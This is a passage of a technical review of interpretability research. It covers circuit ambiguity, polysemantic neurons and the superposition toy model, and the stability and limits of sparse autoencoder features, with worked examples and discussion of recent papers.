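Even rotations leave some ambiguity. Suppose a layer of the addition network stores (*x*, *y*, *z*), and the network adds them up later. With the same base and source as before, swapping the direction that runs equally along *x* and *y* gives (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12, as the original algorithm predicts. A rival algorithm first computes *y* + *z* and then adds *x*. Swapping the direction that runs equally along *y* and *z* gives (1, 5, 6) and an output of 12, as the rival predicts. Both algorithms would score 100% across all pairs of inputs, even though this layer computes neither *x* + *y* nor *y* + *z*.

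### Several circuits for one behaviour

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues examined this ambiguity in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and more than one algorithm that passed the causal tests on the same network.

Redundancy can cause this. If a network stores an answer in two places and outputs the larger value, either copy alone is enough. A researcher who looks for the smallest set of parts that still works will find one copy or the other, depending on where the search begins. Ablating only one copy does no harm, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

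In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart, a set they call an equivalence class. They compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a new kind of intervention may distinguish two circuits that earlier tests could not.

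Joshi and colleagues also want claims to match the type of evidence. A probe that predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request shows only a correlation. If changing the layer makes the model refuse more often, researchers have shown that the intervention works on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues apply the same limit to circuits found by ablation.

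One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts and controls the network well enough. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of decompositions in general. This is reasonable for many practical purposes, but it is a problem for a theorist who wants to explain why training produced a particular circuit, because the search method may have influenced which circuit researchers found. It would be safer to explain what all the equally good circuits have in common.

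## Superposition, from a puzzling neuron to a toy model and a disputed observation

The most obvious parts of a circuit are single neurons. Olah and colleagues found clear meanings for many neurons in InceptionV1, but one in a late layer puzzled them. The attempt to explain such neurons led to the strongest candidate for a theory prompted by an interpretability method.

### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

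The neuron responded strongly both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers saw this in the photographs that activated it most and, as with the curve detectors, through feature visualisation, which optimises images to activate a neuron. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that cat faces and cars shared some subtle property, because some of the optimised images showed eyes and whiskers while others showed shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic.

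Nobody could have discovered this from the classifier's answers, since a network can label cats and cars correctly with or without such a neuron.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how the mixtures arise. A neuron that detected cars passed its signal to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The researchers suggested that the network was saving space by storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. They called this superposition.

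### Polysemanticity and its possible causes

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping the two concepts separate. For example, in the previous section's network, which stored two quantities along tilted axes, each of the two neurons mixes both quantities, so both neurons look polysemantic. This is not superposition, because the network has only as many features as dimensions and the features' directions are perpendicular, so a rotation separates them. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, since a residual stream has no neurons but can hold more features than it has dimensions.

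Rotation is one rival explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, lists five possible reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic, which the review *I Can See Everything* quotes:

- The researcher's tools are too crude.
- The tools are good enough, but the researcher's explanation is bad.
- The network learned badly, because of its architecture or its training data.
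- The neuron started with one concept and branched out into related ones, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation.
- The network put unrelated things in the same neurons because they rarely occur together, which is superposition.

Superposition is the only explanation in which unrelated features must share neurons because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. For several years most researchers preferred it, partly because it came with a mathematical model.

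### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried to explain why neurons often don't match single features. Their new contribution was a network small enough to analyse. The general point that concepts need not line up with neurons was older, and Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit it to a 1986 work by Smolensky.

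The network receives *n* numbers, one for each feature. It compresses them into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then tries to recover the originals:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction and adds the feature's bias, a constant from *b*. ReLU then turns a negative result into zero.

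Each feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. *S* is the sparsity. The loss is the average over inputs of

Σ *I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>)²,

where *I*<sub>i</sub> is the importance of feature *i*. Researchers generate the data themselves, so they know all the true features.

### Five features in two dimensions

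With five equally important features and two dimensions, the network could keep two features and drop three. If the features are sparse enough, it does better by keeping all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.81. When feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are absent, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings.

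| Features present | Readings before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also lowers the reading of the feature that is present, from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors and a larger bias could restore it to 1, but weaker values of the feature would still be read too low.

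The last row shows that the arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 occur together. The network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. Such errors matter little if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, exactly one is present on 20% of inputs and two or more on only 2%. If each is present half the time, two or more are present on 81% of inputs, which makes the pentagon a bad choice.

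The ReLU is essential too. Without it, the unwanted readings for a single feature would stay in the output and their squares would add up to 1.5, whereas leaving the feature out would give a squared error of only 1. A purely linear network gains nothing from this packing, so it keeps the most important features, much as the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied learn the strongest modes first.

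Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They divide the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every feature's vector, including its own. In the pentagon this is

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4.

Five features with 0.4 of a dimension each fill the two dimensions exactly. Two features at opposite ends of a line get 1/2 each, three in a triangle get 2/3 each, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron get 3/4 each. The toy networks developed these shapes during training, though no one had specified them.

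### An abrupt change

Whether a feature shares space depends on its sparsity and importance, and the change from one arrangement to another is sudden. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance *I*, and each is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. We set the bias to zero to keep the calculation short.

If the network drops the second feature, its loss is *Ip*/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. If it stores the two features in opposite directions, +1 and −1, ReLU recovers either one perfectly when it is alone. When both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The loss is then (1 + *I*)*p*²/6, so sharing is better when

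*p* < 2*I* / (1 + *I*).

For *I* = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.18. The network should ignore the second feature just above it and give both features full-length vectors just below it. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They compared a similar calculation with toy networks they had trained and found the same sharp boundary.

This model applies no nonlinear function directly to *h*, so *h* resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore built another version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Some of its neurons came to represent one feature and others several, which reproduced the original puzzle in a network whose features they knew.

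The theory derives polysemantic neurons from the data and the loss, and experiments confirmed new predictions it made about toy networks. But *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Elhage and colleagues saw the toy model's agreement with polysemantic neurons as its best validation. The theory's main evidence outside toy networks was therefore the observation that had prompted it.

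### Scaling laws from superposition

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) used the toy model to explain why larger language models make smaller errors. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that they adjusted a training setting to control how much the stored features overlapped, then compared two extremes.

In weak superposition, the network stores the common features cleanly and drops the rest. Its error comes from the dropped features, so the error depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*<sup>−1.5</sup>. A network of width *m* that drops everything after feature *m* then has an error roughly proportional to *m*<sup>−0.5</sup>, and doubling the width removes 29% of it. If frequency were instead proportional to *i*<sup>−3</sup>,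 doubling the width would remove 75%.

In strong superposition, the network keeps every feature and the error comes from overlaps. This case has a geometric limit. If *N* vectors of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is

(*N* − *m*) / (*m*(*N* − 1)).

For the pentagon, the formula gives 3/8, which is the average of its squared overlaps. When there are far more features than dimensions, the formula is close to 1/*m*, so doubling the width should halve the error, almost regardless of the frequencies.

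Liu, Liu and Gore looked for these overlaps in the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Every token had a vector, and the overlaps between vectors shrank as 1/*m*. The error fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 in these models and 0.88 in data from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, compared with the theory's prediction of 1. At an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of this error instead of 50%.

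This is the theory's best result in real language models, but parts of it would be expected even without the theory. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the largest version has a stream of only 1,600 numbers, so its token vectors have to overlap. Vectors pointing in random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/*m*. The measurement does rule out the weak regime, in which rare tokens would have no vectors of their own. But it concerns tokens, not the abstract features that interpretability researchers look for. It also needs no interpretability method, because anyone with the weights can read the token vectors directly.

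Researchers already knew that loss falls with model size, so the exponent explains a familiar fact. A more demanding prediction is that this source of improvement should end once the model's width reaches the vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own perpendicular direction.

### The neuron reread

Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and helped find the car circuit, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his 2026 essay, he returned to the grid of cats and cars and asked what single thing the neuron might detect. He concluded that it detects V shapes, such as the outline of a cat's face or the front of a car.

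This explanation can be tested on other images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape shared by different objects.

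He also withdraws the interpretation of the car circuit. No later neuron recovers a car feature from the supposed combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing one there. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

The new responses are much better evidence than the original grid, because a researcher can find a shared property in many lists after seeing them. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all of which Italy produces. A patient person could probably find such a link in a random list. The V-shape account would be more secure if it passed tests like those Olah and colleagues gave their curve detectors, such as rotating a plain drawn V and tracing the detector through the incoming weights.

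Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on InceptionV1's architecture. He retrained the network with improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new network are interpretable, while almost none in the original had seemed to be. He also retrained the original design, and its late layers were still messy. When he followed its least interpretable neurons through training, they seemed to spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

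His comparison of network sizes challenges the theory more directly. He trained the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the small versions did not mix unrelated things. They were coarser instead. For example, a small version had one neuron for cars in general where a large version had several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small networks should have shown more of it.

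The toy model can accommodate part of this result. In its standard version, features are independent, so none are similar enough to merge. When Elhage and colleagues trained it on correlated features, a pair sometimes collapsed into one direction that represented both. A general car neuron could arise in the same way. But under this explanation, the packing of unrelated features is less central to vision networks than the theory had suggested. Researchers who applied sparse autoencoders to the original InceptionV1 reported additional curve detectors that were missing from its well-known family of curve neurons, which counts against Cammarata because it suggests that examining single neurons had missed some features.

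### Ninety percent of poles

Language models had seemed even harder to interpret neuron by neuron. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 study. His own project at OpenAI that year could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

His new audit of Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and a pole is one of those two signs. In one of his examples of recursive generalisation, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron, in a frontier model, mostly fired on "pr" but also on some strings of encoded text. When he decoded those strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

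*I Can See Everything* points out that the models, tools and criteria all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the two don't measure the same quantity. A closer comparison comes from GPT-2 XL itself, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The sampling error is roughly four percentage points, too small to explain the difference from 1.7%. A looser definition of "one meaning" could explain some of it, and Cammarata acknowledges that his figures depend on his thresholds, especially for weak activations.

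Counting each pole separately also affects the result. A neuron that was positive for cats and negative for tax law would count as two poles with one feature each, so the audit would record it as clean. Yet two unrelated features at opposite ends of one dimension are the simplest form of superposition in the toy model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a broader version of this complaint. IBTimes UK reports that he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers can explain part of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they have explained all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite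 different when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and better labels for individual neurons would not solve this problem.

Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, so this praise is not a substitute for independent review.

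### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supplied the technical evidence that the essay had lacked. The paper, which Cammarata co-authored, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons.

They first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the average loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 94% of its former probability.

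Next they asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it, then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Counting modes is a better criterion than looking for a shared theme in the top examples, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. They also analysed random directions as a baseline, which tests whether the procedure would find tidy modes in anything.

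Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that read only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. Models also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

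The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because a description such as "the *Titanic*" easily separates a passage about the ship from a random page about gardening. Separating it from passages about other shipwrecks would be much harder, and would reveal a second meaning or a vague boundary. The 73% is more informative because a simulation has to get the strength of the activation roughly right at each token. All three tests work best when a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

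Researchers outside Goodfire also found evidence in favour of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that they could describe a language model's circuits as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because neurons seemed unusable.

### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

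| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

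The study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router. An expert's neurons look selective when researchers test them only on the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. For that model, the study did count the shared expert, a group of always-on neurons that the original test had left alone. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, not 7.8%.

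None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons, and such models may well need more neurons for each token. But even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 had a perfect label, a nearly complete account of one predicted token would still include 286,000 neurons.

### The theory without its first observation

Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream doesn't weaken the case for the structure, because the evidence came from elsewhere. The cat and car neuron is a harder case because it both inspired the idea of superposition and served as evidence for it.

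The neuron still responds to the same photographs, and anyone can run them again. But the description of those responses as unrelated is now in doubt. That description was the researchers' judgement, not something they measured in the network. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the doubt is about the phenomenon rather than the data.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP layers, which contain the neurons. One of her reasons is that overlapping features create noise. In the pentagon, two features together could produce a false reading of another. If neurons compute with overlapping features at every layer, such errors enter each later calculation, and she doubts that correcting them would be worthwhile. She also cites a method for splitting a network's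 weights into simpler components, which found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

Another of her reasons is that the stream has far more need for compression. GPT-2 XL shows the scale of the difference. It has 6,400 neurons in each of 48 layers, or 307,200 in all, and they all write to a stream of 1,600 numbers. If most neurons in even one layer represent a different concept, that layer alone writes more concepts than the stream has dimensions, and their directions have to overlap. Cammarata's evidence for clean neurons is thus an argument for superposition in the stream. (The argument is weaker if many of the concepts are close relatives, since a few shared directions could then represent a large number of them.)

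This narrower theory fits the toy model rather well, because the pentagon represents a layer without neurons. It is also compatible with the result of Liu, Liu and Gore, which concerns the vectors that read the final state of the stream. But Linsefors doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, even where it occurs, and the neurons that the theory was meant to explain would need another explanation. Recursive generalisation is a candidate, but so far it describes how neurons grow without deriving this from the learning rule.

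The two explanations predict different combinations of features in a neuron. Superposition should combine features that seldom occur on the same input, whether or not they are similar, while recursive generalisation should combine similar features. Researchers could test this by checking whether pairs of features that share a neuron are more similar than other pairs that occur together equally rarely.

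## Sparse autoencoders, an instrument built on a hypothesis

The dispute about neurons does not rule out superposition in the residual stream. If the stream holds many features along overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions before they can read the features. A probe finds a direction only for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled.

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on a similar problem. They looked for a set of basic patterns that could reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph when a few of them were added together. The patterns they found resembled those that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to activations. They are built on the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and training finds the list that best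 fits this assumption.

### One activation taken apart

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

which gives one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one entry's direction, usually with length 1. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

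|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *z*<sub>i</sub>

over a very large number of activations, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many entries at once.

After the attention head, the toy network's stream at "Barack" is (2, 3, 1). We encode it with an invented dictionary of five directions. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no biases.

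| Entry | Direction | Dot product with (2, 3, 1) | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American presidents | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| First names | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Sport | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Cookery | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Contracts | (0, −1, 0) | −3 | 0 |

The decoder rebuilds the activation as 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.16, 2.88, 1), with a squared error of 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.46. After the dictionary is learned, a person or another language model looks at texts that activate each entry and writes the labels in the left-hand column, which are not part of the dictionary itself.

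The penalty also shrinks the activations. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the first activation is 3.55, not 3.6. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations, and JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

Researchers can test the method on artificial data whose features they chose. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier test of this kind. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly when it had enough dictionary entries and a sparsity penalty in the right range. But the data consisted of sparse sums of directions, which is the structure the method assumes.

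### Catalogues of features

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and obtained features that were much easier to interpret than its neurons. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary of features, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might reveal a set of "true features".

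In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script and sycophantic praise. Their larger dictionaries had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature's direction can control the output, but at a strength the model never produces by itself.

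Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, reported the extra curve detectors that are evidence against Cammarata's view of neurons. Gorton tested the autoencoders' features on artificial images of curves with known orientation and radius. Some features matched known neurons, and others filled gaps in the known family by responding to orientations that no neuron responds to. A neuron that had seemed to detect two very different curves split mainly into one feature for each. A leftover feature responded to both curves, but it weakened as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty.

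Because the artificial curves don't depend on the autoencoder, this is good evidence that the patterns are in the network. The method was also needed, since years of looking at neurons had not revealed these detectors. But Gorton presents the detectors as examples and doesn't claim to have shown how typical they are.

### The same scores from a random network

Researchers test few features that way. Usually, they have a language model read some texts that activate a feature and write an explanation of it. The model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts are the ones that activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's score.

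Heap and colleagues tested what this score measures. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies in which they had replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and spread of each weight matrix. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Features from the trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. A control in which a token received a new random vector each time it occurred scored near chance, so the method does not give high scores to all features.

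A short calculation suggests why a random network does so well. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the feature directions and only a few entries of *z* are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a sum of the same few features along new directions. If "Tuesday" has a direction before the layer, it still has one afterwards. Nonlinear functions complicate this, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues the sparse structure remained and perhaps became sharper.

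The features of a random network are present in its activations, so they are not quite artifacts, but they come from the text rather than from training. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. The number grew with depth in trained models but stayed at one or a few in random models. The usual score does not reflect this difference, which is what a theory of deep learning would have to explain.

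### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features, though possibly in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M. The two were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the entries one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, which allows an angle of up to about 46°.

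Only 42% of the features were shared. In dictionaries with about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the feature paired with it in another dictionary was only 0.10.

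*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had reported that training was robust to the random seed, using two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that such reports came from smaller dictionaries and the older penalty-based design, a design they also found to be more stable than TopK.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. Their matching rule was looser because it used only decoder directions and let several features match the same partner. They also compared autoencoder designs, each with 16,384 entries.

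| Design | Features active per token | Variance explained | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Features that reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible design gives the least accurate reconstruction. More training doesn't remove the instability either, since with TopK the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

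Unstable features matter less to the network's predictions. Removing a random set of stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable features also tended to describe surface patterns, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. On a GPT-2 with random weights, explanations could still score well, but the share of stable features collapsed, so retraining detects a failure that the explanation score does not.

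Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a reason for the instability. They generated artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had no special arrangement and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so many different sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well. The starting weights determine which set the autoencoder finds.

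In GPT-2, the unstable features span a similar region from run to run, as this account predicts. But the region's effective size is about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random regions that size would already capture about 60% of each other. A more informative result is that the strongest directions in one dictionary's unstable region described another dictionary's unstable region almost as well as that region's own strongest directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

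They also pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

### Blue squares and the word "short"

Reproducible features could still be the wrong ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if the set is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They tested completeness and indivisibility using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, all for one layer of GPT-2.

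One test of completeness moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. It tended to improve when a feature had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's error was much higher where that feature was active than elsewhere. So the smallest dictionary was missing information, not just representing it more coarsely.

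Larger dictionaries also merge features, as in the second section's example, where adding the direction (1, 1) let one entry replace two. Merging lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, representing a blue square with separate entries takes activations that add up to 2, while one merged entry takes an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine entries will therefore have a lower penalty if it uses the nine combinations rather than the six basic features.

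Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they don't fully account for the features. Using a second autoencoder also assumes that there are parts to find, though the parts it found resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on activations, which makes them more credible.

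The sparsity penalty can also cause a feature that looks simple to miss some of the cases it seems to cover. The word "short" starts with S, so separate entries for "short" and "starts with S" would again incur a penalty of 2, against 1.41 for one entry that contains both directions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". As a detector of tokens that start with S, the feature had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a detector's responses that are right with the share of cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1.

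A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, but the feature was about five times as strong, so it supplied roughly the missing amount. Removing this feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, while removing everything except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it.

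Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, it mixed them. They prove that this mixing lowers the loss. The autoencoder missed a true set of features that did exist in this data, so the fact that different autoencoders find different sets doesn't show that networks lack a canonical one.

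### What each design can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which inputs can activate a single dictionary entry. In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, an entry is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In TopK autoencoders, an entry is active only if its value is among the k largest, so the region of inputs that activate it can have other shapes. However, TopK gives every input the same number of active entries, however complex the concept.

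They tested this on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU entries reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't separate. On five other clusters, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension.

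Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an autoencoder that measures distances to reference points instead of taking dot products. It scored 1 on both of the first two clusters. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the tests covered only concepts that exclude one another. A feature that appears under several designs is therefore better supported than one that reappears only across seeds of a single design.

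### Probes, and replies from defenders

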